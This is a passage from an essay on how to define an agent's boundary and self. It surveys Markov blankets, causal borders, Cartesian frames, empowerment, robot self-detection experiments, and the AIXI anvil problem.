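Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X provides about Y when Z is already known. One can average the leaks over time or take the largest value. If both leaks are zero, the boundary is perfect.

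The machine with the lamp has no leaks, because its memory and the lamp each depend only on the output one step earlier. The machine with the power fluctuation leaks. If each fluctuation is independent of the last and sets the probability of the next output at 90% or 10%, the infiltration is 0.53 bits per step, out of a possible 1.

Zero infiltration also gives an agent much of what it needs to learn its own effects. If the next output depends only on V, A and P, then someone who knows those three learns nothing more about the environment from the output. This is the earlier condition P(u | a, k) = P(u | k), with V, A and P as the agent's knowledge. But the agent would have to know everything inside it that affects its output, and few machines record all of this.

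For Critch, a living system must also make decisions that maintain its boundary. He represents these decisions with a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. No such rule can describe the system perfectly unless infiltration is zero. A boundary can still open without being violated. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, information crosses both membranes, but Critch does not count this as a violation if each paramecium opened its membrane by following its own decision rule.

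Calculating infiltration exactly requires the complete state of the world at every step, but the agent has access to at most V, A and P. A deterministic machine could rerun its program from a saved state and compare the result with its actual memory. A difference would show that something outside the machine had affected its memory, but would not identify the cause.

### Searching recordings for agents

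An observer with recordings of many unlabelled variables could look for agents by looking for blankets. One procedure, unsupervised agent discovery, has five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Sort the rest into clusters that share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak, because no real boundary is perfectly tight.
4. If a test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
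5. Classify the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

In simulations with simple controllers, the procedure misclassified variables that rarely changed, unless the recording was very long. It soon merged controllers that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also merged separate solar panels that responded identically to sunlight, and the blanket test confirmed the result. The procedure would presumably merge the two players in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma too, although each has its own casing and interface.

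Some decision theorists would welcome that. As Critch describes it, an agent following functional decision theory should draw its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. He points out that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, where one still has to decide what counts as an input and when two algorithms are similar enough to treat as the same.

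A more basic limitation of the procedure, for machines like the one with the power fluctuation, is that the clusters may be wrong if the recordings leave out a common cause, and nothing in the recordings will reveal the error.

### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Some supporters of the free energy principle identify Markov blankets with physical boundaries. According to *Multiscale integration*, for example, a cell's Markov blanket is its membrane.

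*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) objects that such claims confuse what it calls Pearl blankets with Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a tool for inference, a set of variables in a model that a statistician can use to determine which other variables to ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not show that the world contains a Friston blanket. That inference needs further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't supply.

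If a model of the machine with the power fluctuation leaves out the power supply, the output and sensor can form a blanket around the controller. Adding the power supply to the model may remove the blanket, even though the machine hasn't changed.

The replies vary in how much they concede. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and random processes that unfold over time. It also defends an instrumentalist reading of the free energy principle as a useful way to model systems. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two interpretations. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more pessimistic than Bruineberg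 and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle where the mind ends.

The first reply may be right about the mathematics, but the gap remains, because a model of a random process also has to leave things out. The instrumentalist reading avoids the objection but no longer specifies where a machine really ends. Some supporters of the principle had already accepted something like this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the edges of a blanket "essentially relative and variable" and describes an organism as a nearly endless series of blankets within blankets.

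Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), bears most directly on embedded agents. It argues that an agent needs more than a causal model of the world to learn by intervention. To work out what its actions did, the agent must also represent its own boundary and how it relates to the world. On this view, the blanket depends on the observer, which in this case is the agent itself.

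### Causal borders

The edge of a system is hard to find from correlations because they do not separate what the system contributes from what its environment contributes, as *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) points out. Interventions can separate the two, and integrated information theory, best known as a theory of consciousness, uses interventions to draw a border around parts that work as a whole.

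Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, applied the theory to a simple model of cell division in yeast. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent, and some of them activate or inhibit others. For any group of proteins, the method uses the do-operator to work out how the group's current state constrains its possible past and future states, while everything outside the group stays fixed. It then cuts the group in two, in whichever way does the least damage, and measures what is lost:

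Φ = min over cuts of D(C, C_cut)

Here C is the full set of constraints, C_cut is what remains after the cut, and D is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which the simulated infant experiment also used. If Φ is above zero, the group can't be divided without losing some of the constraints. A causal border surrounds any group for which Φ is at a local maximum.

In the final state of the cycle, a group of eight proteins had the highest Φ, 0.431. The ninth protein, SK, affects the others, but nothing in the network affects it, so it can't be part of any integrated group. The same eight proteins formed a local maximum in all eight states of the cycle that the method could analyse. But when the network was in a state outside the normal cycle, with only SK active, the only border surrounded six proteins.

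Marshall and colleagues also analysed a reduced network that had only the connections it needed to go through the same cycle. The network as a whole had a Φ of zero, and its largest integrated group was a local maximum in only three of the eight states. An observer who watched only the normal cycle could not have told the two networks apart, although they have different causal borders.

By this standard, much of a machine may be outside its own border. A camera that only sends signals to the processor is outside, like SK, and so is a motor that sends nothing back. Marshall and colleagues consider the possibility that a cell's membrane is outside the cell's causal border and only provides good conditions for what is inside.

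The group of proteins that best controls the network from outside also differs from the group that controls it from inside. Of the network's 512 possible states, 378 normally lead to the end of the cycle. If an experimenter holds four particular proteins in their final states, all 512 do. But these four have no irreducible causal power as a group within the network. A group of three proteins, two of them among the four, pushes the four towards their final states from inside.

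In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest that an agent needs a stable border that it defines and maintains itself, and that its actions must also originate inside that border. They measured the second property in simulated creatures that evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks. Each had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes of movement in creatures that had evolved with only one sensor than in those with two, because a creature with one sensor has to rely more on memory. The same movement by the same creature could also have different causes at different times. Juel and colleagues took the designed set of nodes as the agent, rather than searching for the creatures' borders.

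Searching every group of elements quickly becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. Eight elements can form 255 groups, but 300 can form about 2 × 10^90. The method also requires either an established model or experiments on every element, and an agent can hardly put its own processor through every possible state and record the results.

### Changing what actions do

One can also look for an agent by changing the effects of its actions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

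In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and there may be cheese to its left or right. The mouse chooses a direction, D, but the floor is icy, so it may slip and end up on the other side. Its new position, X, determines whether it gets the cheese, U. (This U is unrelated to the power fluctuation.) The graph is:

D → X → U

Each variable also has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, that of X is the iciness of the floor, and that of U is where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy responds. If the mouse slips 20% of the time, it should head towards the cheese, and it will get there 80% of the time. If it slips 80% of the time, it should head away from the cheese. A mouse that learns will change direction, but a clockwork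 mouse won't.

The experimenter also has to find out what the mouse is adapting for. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the policy stops responding to the ice, so the mouse cared about the ice only because of the cheese. An influence from one mechanism to another is terminal if it remains when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects any later variable. The influence of the cheese's location on the policy is terminal because U has no further effects in the graph. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm marks a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal influence, and as a goal if its mechanism exerts one, so it marks D as the decision and U as the goal.

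This test can put the boundary of an agent in surprising places. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with its engineers may be one, because the engineers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a trained neural network may fail the test even though the network and its training process together pass it.

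The experimenter must also know which quantities are mechanisms and which are ordinary variables. Repeating the task helps to distinguish them, because the iciness of the floor can stay the same while the mouse's position changes from one attempt to the next. An agent could run part of the test on itself by changing how icy the floor is and seeing whether its own choices change, but only for mechanisms it can alter.

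### A boundary between levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that approaches like the one by Kenton and colleagues describe agents from outside and don't explain what starts an action. In their own model, the important boundary is inside the system, between two levels with different laws.

The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities, and it includes both the agent's body and its environment. The upper level contains functions that these quantities determine, such as the input–output behaviour of two neural networks, X and Y. Such functions can't change unless something physical changes, so on their own they have no separate influence. Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a list of symbols, c, that specifies an equation between the functions. One example is XY = YX, which requires the two networks to give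 the same result in either order. For a test input d, the error is

X(Y(d)) − Y(X(d))

Feedback at the lower level adjusts the networks to reduce this error. A separate rule at the upper level can replace c with a different equation, which the lower level then has to satisfy. Ohmura and colleagues identify this rule with the "I" that starts an action. They argue that if the rule never changed c, the upper level would have no causal power of its own.

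This shows how a machine could switch goals by following a rule that the lower-level equations leave out. It is less clear that the rule marks a boundary in the world. Any real machine has to store c in something physical, such as a memory chip. The upper level is independent of the lower only because the model's lower level excludes that memory, and another model of the same machine could include it. Ohmura and colleagues also set aside how a system determines its own boundary with its environment. They say that an action can start inside a system only if the system is already distinct from its environment. Their proposal therefore adds to the other boundaries rather than replacing them.

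### One world, many frames

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames make the choice of boundary explicit. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that maps each pair of option and environment to the resulting world. The definition does not require a world to have only one correct frame.

Suppose a heating system has a switch and a valve, and heat reaches the room only if the switch is on and the valve is open. If the agent is only the switch, the valve belongs to the environment, and neither of the agent's two options guarantees heat. If the agent is both the switch and the valve, it has four options, one of which guarantees heat. The valve's state is part of the environment in the first case and part of the agent's choice in the second. With n such parts, there are 2^n ways to divide them between the agent and the environment, including two that leave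 one side empty.

Critch says his definition is much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent further divided into its boundary and its viscera.

David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency depends on the frame, so measuring how much agency a system has requires choosing a frame first. For example, a thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but may pass it when considered together with its engineers. Once someone has chosen a frame for the heating system, whether the agent can guarantee heat is a matter of fact, so agency is not just a matter of opinion.

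Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. A useful rule for choosing among them can't rely only on minimizing infiltration and exfiltration, because both are zero when the agent is the whole world and there is no environment. The rule also needs a reason to prefer a smaller agent.

Where an agent draws its boundary determines what it will learn about its own effects. In the case of the thermometer warmed by the agent's own processor, if the agent draws its boundary around the controller, it can learn the total effect of a command, including the heat. If it draws the boundary further out, so that the processor's heat counts as internal, the thermometer is no longer a purely sensory channel, because something inside the agent affects it directly.

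## Whether the boundary can serve as the criterion of self

An agent that knows which of its inputs depend on its outputs may still not know which things in the world are part of it. The boundary of its machine looks like a natural criterion, and the argument for using it has four premises:

1. An agent's self is whatever its choices set directly and whatever its observations pass through.
2. These crossings occur at the machine's boundary.
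3. The agent can find that boundary from its own data.
4. The boundary stays the same for as long as the self does.

Each of the four premises is plausible for some boundary, but they are not all plausible for the same one. If all four were true of a single boundary, an agent could learn where it ends by finding that boundary, and keep track of itself over time by tracking it.

### What choices set and observations pass through

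Every agent must be able to act and observe, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by little more than this. The interface consists of at least two possible actions and at least two possible observations. An agent is any rule that turns the history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. The definition doesn't specify what the agent is made of or what it wants, so it covers robots, animals and programs.

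An agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns the same history into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the names of actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. So an interface separates two sides but doesn't determine which one is the self.

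Defining the self as the side of the boundary that chooses is circular unless we can say what the chooser is. *On Being Someone* raises this problem, since saying that I choose to wink but not to blink doesn't explain what the "I" is or where to find it. *ACI#6* raises a related point about Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which derive inputs and outputs from an agent's freedom to choose but keep choosing as a key concept. A robot's designer can avoid the circularity by pointing to the program that selects the outputs, but then the designer has used the program to identify the self before looking for a boundary.

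The word "directly" causes more trouble. In *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) considers whether a beaver's dam is part of the beaver. The beaver controls its limbs more directly than the dam, which might be a reason to exclude the dam, but it controls its motor nerves more directly still, and nobody would conclude that the beaver ends inside its legs. Similarly, a robot's program sets a number in memory, which sets a voltage, which turns a motor, which moves an arm. If "directly" means with no intermediate steps, the self ends at the number. If it allows intermediate steps, we need a reason to stop at the arm and not at whatever the arm pushes.

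### Where the crossings happen

In a self-contained robot, commands take effect through the motors and observations enter through the sensors. You could draw a surface around the robot that every input and output would cross.

Many agents aren't like this. A program running on a computer in a data centre can fly a drone kilometres away. Two programs on one computer can exchange messages that never leave the casing. Dennett's example is a termite colony, which defends its territory and builds elaborate mounds, although it has no membrane around it and its parts need not touch.

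A defender of the premise can reply that the boundary is wherever the crossings occur, which makes the premise true by definition. But then the boundary is the interface, not the casing, and nobody can find it just by looking at the machine.

### Finding the boundary from the inside

There is good experimental evidence that an agent can find its own body. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, had a robot arm make 500 random movements over about 45 minutes while a camera on a tripod tracked six coloured markers on it. The robot first learned the usual delay between a command and a visible movement, which was slightly over a second. It then calculated two fractions for each marker:

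necessity = movements at the expected delay / commands

sufficiency = movements at the expected delay / all movements of the marker

The robot classified a marker as "self" if both fractions were above 0.75. A marker on the shoulder doesn't move when only the wrist turns, so the robot calculated necessity separately for each combination of joints and required only one of those values to be high.

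Stoytchev then used a video effect to add a second robot, which moved independently. The first robot classified all 12 markers correctly. Its own markers scored above 0.9 on both measures, and the other robot's scored below 0.25. Five-month-old infants could also tell live images of their own legs from a recording of another baby's, though they saw only moving dots on a screen.

The robot's commands were random, so nothing in the room was likely to confound them. But the robot started with a list of its motor commands and a record of when it issued each one. It used its outputs to find its body and never had to discover what they were. The method also couldn't classify the camera, because the camera had no marker in its own picture. Yet the camera belongs to the self under the first premise, since every observation passed through it.

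A comment on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* describes a more general form of this problem. We need to know where the agent is at each moment to know which variables to test as its blanket, but if we knew which variables form the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent is. The commenter accepts this argument but still thinks agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, and concludes that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about where the agent is.

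An agent can supply the missing part by starting with a provisional list of its channels and improving it. The robot similarly started with its motor commands. So the third premise is true of the body if the agent already has a list of its outputs, but an agent can't find its whole interface from data alone.

### Lasting as long as the self

A stable boundary is useful to a learning agent. If a technician replaces a robot's arm, the forward model the robot learned with the old arm will make wrong predictions, and its old records will describe effects that its commands no longer have. Machines often keep the same sensors and motors for years, and animals maintain their boundary by constantly repairing their skin.

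However, some boundaries move while the self apparently stays the same. Dennett argues that when a hermit crab adopts a discarded shell, the shell comes inside the crab's boundary just as much as a snail's own shell is inside the snail's. Clark similarly argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property doesn't pick out a unique or stationary boundary in living things. He sees this as support for the view that minds can extend beyond the brain.

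If a self survives gradual changes to its boundary, as a ship survives the replacement of its planks, something must connect the old boundary to the new one. The best candidate is the process that was inside both. The opposite case also points to the process. If a technician erases a robot's program and installs a different one, the casing and interface stay the same, but few people would say that the same agent is still there.

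### Seven cases

We can compare the boundaries using a robot with an arm, a camera and an onboard computer whose program makes the robot's choices. For the tool, the limb, the mirror image and the remote memory, the question is whether the item is part of the agent. For the two programs and the two copies, it is how many agents there are. For the program on new hardware, it is whether it is still the same agent. The disconnected limb is an arm that is still bolted on but whose cable is severed. "Control" means the agent's commands reliably affect the item.

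| Case | Casing | Interface | Markov blanket | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripped tool | Outside | Outside | Outside if the blanket is at the hand, inside if it is at the tool's tip | Inside |
| Disconnected limb | Inside | Outside | Outside a blanket around the controller | Outside |
| The agent's image in a mirror | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Memory on a remote server | Outside | Inside only if the network link counts as internal wiring | Inside only if the blanket goes around the server too | Inside, though others may control it as well |
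| Two programs on one computer | One agent | Two agents | Two, unless shared hardware links their states | Two, unless one controls the other |
| Two copies of one program on separate computers | Two agents | Two agents | Possibly one, because their states match | Two agents |
| Program moved to new hardware | A different agent | The same, if the channels are the same | Undecided, because the variables are new | The same, if it can still affect the same things |

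No two of these criteria agree on every case. For example, the Markov blanket and control criteria disagree about the two copies. The copies' choices may be evidence about each other, but forcing one copy's output doesn't change the other's, so each copy controls only its own output.

Stoytchev tested something close to the mirror case by showing his robot live video of its arm, filmed by a second camera, on a television. At first, three of the six markers on the screen failed the sufficiency test because the picture sometimes cut them off. Stoytchev then had the robot ignore a marker's movements after a command if the marker was visible in less than 80% of the frames just after that command. With this change, the robot classified five of the six markers as "self". It missed the sixth because that marker looked too similar to the wall behind it.

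This result is useful because a robot can use such an image to guide its hand towards an object it can't see directly. But an image of the arm isn't part of the arm. If someone smashes the television, the robot loses a source of information but isn't damaged.

### Control and empowerment

Dennett's own criterion is "You are what you control and care for." He regards a minimal self as an organisation that distinguishes, controls and preserves parts of the world. In this sense even a lobster has a minimal self, because it doesn't eat itself when it is hungry.

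There is a standard measure of the control half of the slogan. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

empowerment = max over p(a_1, …, a_n) of I(A_1, …, A_n ; O_n)

Here, I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a series of n actions provides about the observation that follows. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If a robot can see a lamp and has a switch that always turns the lamp on or off, the robot's empowerment through the switch is one bit, but it would be zero if the switch did nothing.

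The maximum matters because it treats the actions as if someone could choose them freely. In the numerical example of the machine with a power fluctuation, the signal has no effect on the sensor, so the machine's empowerment is zero. But the mutual information calculated from the machine's records would be 0.17 bits per step, all of it due to the fluctuation.

Abel and colleagues define a counterpart called plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence its actions:

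plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A)

The arrow stands for directed information. This is the information that the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide, summed over the steps. Abel and colleagues also use directed information to define empowerment for agents that react to what they observe. Since an environment has the same form as an agent, each one's plasticity equals the other's empowerment.

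They also prove that an agent can't maximise both over the same period. In their example, a mouse moves between rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a random process sets the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not influence it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. The rooms in between allow some learning and some influence.

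Plasticity doesn't fully measure what passes through an agent's sensors, because it is zero in any deterministic environment. A robot in such an environment may depend on its camera for every move, but its observations could not have been different given its actions, so they count as having no influence on those actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the influence on an agent's memory or beliefs instead could avoid this.

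High empowerment over something doesn't make it part of the self. A robot may have one bit of empowerment over a lamp across the room and one bit over a gripper that opens and closes, but only the gripper is part of its body. Abel and colleagues describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has more possible bets when she has more chips, and her empowerment increases with her influence over Bob's play, but this doesn't make Bob part of Alice.

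Low control doesn't exclude something from the self either. A robot may be unable to move its own camera, and people have no direct control over their blood flow. Adding "care for" to the slogan excludes the lamp if the robot doesn't protect it. But shepherds control and care for their sheep, so the slogan still includes too much. Dennett says every word of it needs refining but deliberately leaves it as it is.

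### Predictability and the process that chooses

In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2009) calls the distinction between body and world artificial. On his view, the body seems special only because it is the most consistent, predictable and verifiable part of the environment. A robot should therefore explore its body with the same methods it uses for everything else, and it will come to recognise its body as the part whose behaviour it can check most reliably.

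Taken literally, a criterion of predictability would make a wall part of the robot, because a wall is even easier to predict than an arm. The criterion has to be how predictably something responds to the robot's commands. Stoytchev's experiments used this version. When he put six markers on the wall behind the arm, the robot classified them all as "other", because they hardly ever appeared to move after a command.

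A good enough imitator could still fool the robot. Stoytchev had a simulated second robot copy the first with a lag of two-thirds of a second. The first robot could tell itself from the imitator because it already knew its own delay and accepted movements as its own only if their delay was within 25% of that value. Under that rule, it would often have mistaken the imitator for part of itself if the lag had been less than about a quarter of a second. When the robot had to learn its delay with the imitator in view, its estimate fell between the two robots' delays. Stoytchev points out that nobody imitates an infant or animal this consistently for so long.

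Predictability has a deeper problem as a criterion of self. Jessica Taylor argues that a deterministic agent may be unable to know its next choice before making it. The process that makes its choices may then be among the things the agent predicts worst, even though it seems most central to the agent.

One could therefore identify the self with that process. Here are the two criteria applied to the same cases:

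| Case | What the agent predicts best from its commands | The process that makes its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gripped tool | Inside, once the agent has learned how the tool moves | Outside |
| Disconnected limb | Outside | Outside |
| The agent's image in a mirror | Inside | Outside |
| Memory on a remote server | Inside, if nothing else changes it | Inside, if the agent's choices depend on it |
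| Two programs on one computer | Two agents | Two agents |
| Two copies of one program on separate computers | Possibly one, while their inputs match | One algorithm, but two runs of it |
| Program moved to new hardware | Different, until it learns how the new body responds | The same, if its code and memory move with it |

The decision process gives the most plausible answers for the mirror image and the program on new hardware. It also allows several selves in one body. Dennett argues that this would be no more metaphysically extravagant than one self per body. He cites multiple personality disorder as evidence. Psychiatrists now call it dissociative identity disorder and still dispute its causes.

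For copies, however, the answer depends on what "process" means. If it means the algorithm, the two copies are one self. If it means a particular run of the algorithm, they are two selves, and each restart of a program may create a new one.

It is also unclear which parts of the world belong to the process. A power fluctuation can change what a machine does, but we wouldn't normally say it helps the machine decide. A termite colony has no central decision-maker. Its raids and building work result from many individuals influencing one another. Dennett thinks most systems that appear to have central controllers actually work this way.

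Defining the self so narrowly also has a practical drawback, because an agent can then disown its actions. People sometimes disown their words by saying "That wasn't the real me talking", and Dennett warns that if you make yourself small enough, you can treat almost everything as external. A robot that identified only with its decision process could attribute a collision to its arm rather than to itself.

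### Two meanings of "mine"

Research on people suggests that no single criterion covers every use of "mine". In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) distinguish the sense of being the one who causes an action (agency) from the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience (ownership). If someone else lifts your arm, you feel that the arm is yours but not that you moved it.

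An experiment that Stoytchev describes produces a feeling of ownership without control. A volunteer puts one arm under a table, and the experimenter taps and strokes the arm and the tabletop in exactly the same rhythm. After about two minutes, the volunteer feels as if the table is part of their body, although they can't move it.

People control a computer's mouse pointer precisely. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, it can't join the body schema, the brain's representation of the body's structure and position, as a hand-held tool can, because it isn't physically continuous with the body. Using a pointer may instead change how the brain represents the space around the body.

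A robot can make a similar distinction without having feelings. If a person pushes its arm, the joint sensors register the movement, but nothing in the command record explains it. The robot should count the movement as happening to its body when it checks for damage, but not as its own action when it learns what its commands do. If it could only label the movement "self" or "other", it would get one of these tasks wrong.

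### Whether robust agency needs a self

Some people argue that an agent can cope with changing or hostile surroundings only if it actively maintains a self distinct from them. Dennett supports part of this argument with biology. An organism that tries to preserve itself can't preserve the whole world too, so it needs a boundary between itself and everything else. The immune system defends that boundary without central control or a plan. Antibodies react to molecules whose shapes fit them, and sometimes attack the body's own cells by mistake.

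The argument also applies to computation. An agent needs some way to decide which problems are worth the time and energy it takes to think about them, and it can do this by weighing its own losses and gains. Chris Fields and Michael Levin suggested in 2019 that cells came to live together in bodies for a related reason, because copies of themselves are more predictable neighbours than the open environment.

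These are mostly analogies, and they fit best when an agent has to keep itself going. A chess program can beat opponents who try to mislead it without doing anything to keep itself running. If its server fails, an engineer restarts it. Supporters of the thesis can reply that chess is a narrow task and that the engineer is part of the system that maintains the program. But if whoever maintains an agent always counts as part of it, no example could be evidence against the thesis.

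Abel and colleagues suggest a much weaker requirement for agency in general, under which a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat in a draughty room meets this condition because the temperature and the heater influence each other, even though the thermostat does nothing to maintain itself.

Even if robust agents must maintain a self, they may do it by changing their boundaries. A hermit crab, for example, needs a larger shell as it grows. Stoytchev suggests that a robot made of identical modules could test whether a faulty module is still attached by checking whether the module moves along with another module's motors. The robot could then repair itself or stop counting the module as part of its body.

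### Where a boundary criterion works

A boundary is a good criterion for questions about signals and physical damage. An engineer deciding which channels to record, or checking which ones an attacker could use, needs to know the interface, including unofficial channels like the power cable. A robot needs to know the size of its casing and anything it is carrying to fit through a doorway. Calculating empowerment or plasticity requires choosing an interface first, because both measure what crosses it.

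Finding out what an agent controls requires experiments on its outputs, since it may control a distant lamp but not its own severed arm. Questions about identity depend mainly on the process that makes the choices, so someone asking whether a program survived a move to new hardware would check its code and memory. To tell whether it knocked over a cup, a robot needs its record of commands and a model of their effects. Contact between its casing and the cup isn't enough evidence, because somebody may have pushed the robot.

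## Learned self-models and fixed representations

An agent's self-model is the part of its world model that represents the agent itself. A robot's self-model might include the length of its arm and the effects of its commands. The robot can learn this model from experience, or a designer can write it in advance. A self-model is a fixed representation if a designer sets it and experience cannot revise it.

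Most agents combine the two, so it helps to ask four questions about each thing an agent represents about itself:

1. What sets its content?
2. What could show that it is wrong?
3. Does it change when the machine changes?
4. Can the agent read it, or only use it?

A robot can read its arm's length if it can look up the number for a new purpose, such as deciding whether it can reach a shelf. A reflex tuned to that length also uses the information, but the robot can't use the reflex to decide whether it can reach the shelf.

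The simplest fixed self-model is a body model written by hand. An engineer measures a robot's arm and types 60 cm into a file, and the program uses this number to calculate where the hand is. If a technician later fits an arm 10 cm shorter, the hand will keep stopping short of its targets. An engineer could correct the file, but the program has no step for changing the number, so the robot can't learn the length of its new arm.

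### A reserved symbol for the agent

A designer can also fix the symbol under which an agent stores facts about itself. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, start from a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag. The bag was in his own cart. A description of the culprit would have made him check his cart only if he also believed that the description fitted him.

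They replace Perry with JP-B4, a robot that is leaking oil. Under its rules, a leaking robot needs repair, and its repair procedure is to find the robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. If JP-B4 stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. If the designer adds a special case, so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop, the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" has the right effect, although it doesn't contain the word "I".

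Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol represents the self because of its connection to action. "JP-B4" is a self-representation for the robot if it meets three conditions:

- JP-B4 uses the symbol to represent something.
- The symbol represents JP-B4.
- When JP-B4 sets out to do something to whatever the symbol represents, it does it to itself.

For Perry, the description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" met the first two conditions but not the third, because it would have led him to look for a bearded man. Anderson and Perlis also mention patients with certain kinds of brain damage who, when told to put cream on their face, put it on their reflection in the mirror.

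The robot still has to store the right facts under the symbol. It could learn that the leaking robot is JP-B4 from another description of JP-B4, but then it would need to know that this description fits too, and so on. Anderson and Perlis stop this regress through the robot's wiring. A joint sensor only measures one robot, so the designer can have its readings stored under "JP-B4" automatically. The designer can also centre the robot's visual coordinates on its own body, so that the object containing the centre counts as JP-B4. With a movable camera, this works only if the robot knows the camera's position, which it can get from joint sensors. If the robot then sees oil where its joint sensors locate its elbow, it can conclude that it is leaking.

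JP-B4 therefore learns facts about itself from experience, but its designer supplies the symbol and the rules for storing facts under it. It can discover that it is leaking, but not that its storage rules are wrong. If a technician crossed some cables and JP-B4 began to receive another robot's joint readings, it would store them as facts about itself.

Anderson and Perlis accept that such rules operate even against the agent's better judgement. In their thought experiment, you wake up in a laboratory in control of a robot body. You would immediately take the body to be yours, even if you firmly believed that such a transplant was impossible. A fixed rule can therefore let an agent update its picture of its body very quickly when the body changes.

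### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI's fixed representation of itself contains much less. It includes the actions AIXI can send and the observations it can receive, but nothing about an arm or a computer. AIXI also has no beliefs about where its actions come from.

This leads to the anvil problem. An agent like AIXI that controls a robot might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. It could predict that the anvil would crush the computer, but it couldn't infer from this that it would lose the ability to choose, because in its hypotheses nothing inside the computer makes its choices.

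Wyeth, who studied joint AIXI with Hutter, replies that a slightly modified AIXI could learn from suitable experience to avoid the anvil. Suppose engineers put a harmless probe in its computer, and the probe sometimes changes its output. AIXI chooses to raise the arm, the probe changes the command to "lower", and the camera shows the arm going down.

If AIXI's memory records the action as "lower", the record looks normal, because the arm went down after a command to lower it. AIXI carries on as if someone else had briefly taken the controls and chosen badly, and it learns nothing about the probe.

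Wyeth's version ignores the recorded action and works out what it would have chosen given its observations. It concludes that it chose "raise" and sees that the arm went down. After enough such episodes, it learns that its choices have different effects when the probe is on. Wyeth proves that this agent, when its actions are altered, receives any series of observations with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that included the alteration. It therefore handles interference as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment, provided the interference is computable.

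The rest of the argument is informal. An agent that has learned how small disturbances to a certain box affect its actions should expect an anvil to affect them permanently. It would expect to lose all future reward, so it would leave the anvil alone. This depends on engineers giving it the right lessons before it can reach an anvil. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and Wyeth says some approximations might mistake their own past errors for interference.

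The modified agent still can't believe that its choices depend on the box, so its fixed representation hasn't changed. It has learned when its output channel fails, which may be enough to keep it safe.

Designers could also add a fixed pain signal, a low reward whenever sensors detect damage. The agent could learn to avoid pain long before it knew that pain indicated damage. People seem to rely on something similar, since those who can't feel pain often injure themselves severely and sometimes lose limbs.

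### Robots that learn their own bodies

A robot can learn much more about its body than its designer tells it. In 1997, David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers described a simulated robot that received a list of sensor readings and could set a list of motor signals, but didn't know what any of them meant. It first grouped sensors whose readings tended to be similar. It then mapped each group by placing the most similar sensors closest together, which revealed that its distance sensors formed a ring. Finally, it sent random motor signals, averaged the changes that followed, and reduced them to a few basic effects, such as turning and moving forward.

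Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot in 2006 that could update its self-model after damage. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for models of its structure that would explain the result. It kept 15 candidate models at a time. For its next movement, it chose one for which their predictions differed most, because identical predictions wouldn't help it choose between them. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and found a different gait.

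This procedure also protects against confounding. The robot chose its test movements by comparing its models, so a hidden condition in the room was unlikely to influence both the movement and the tilt.

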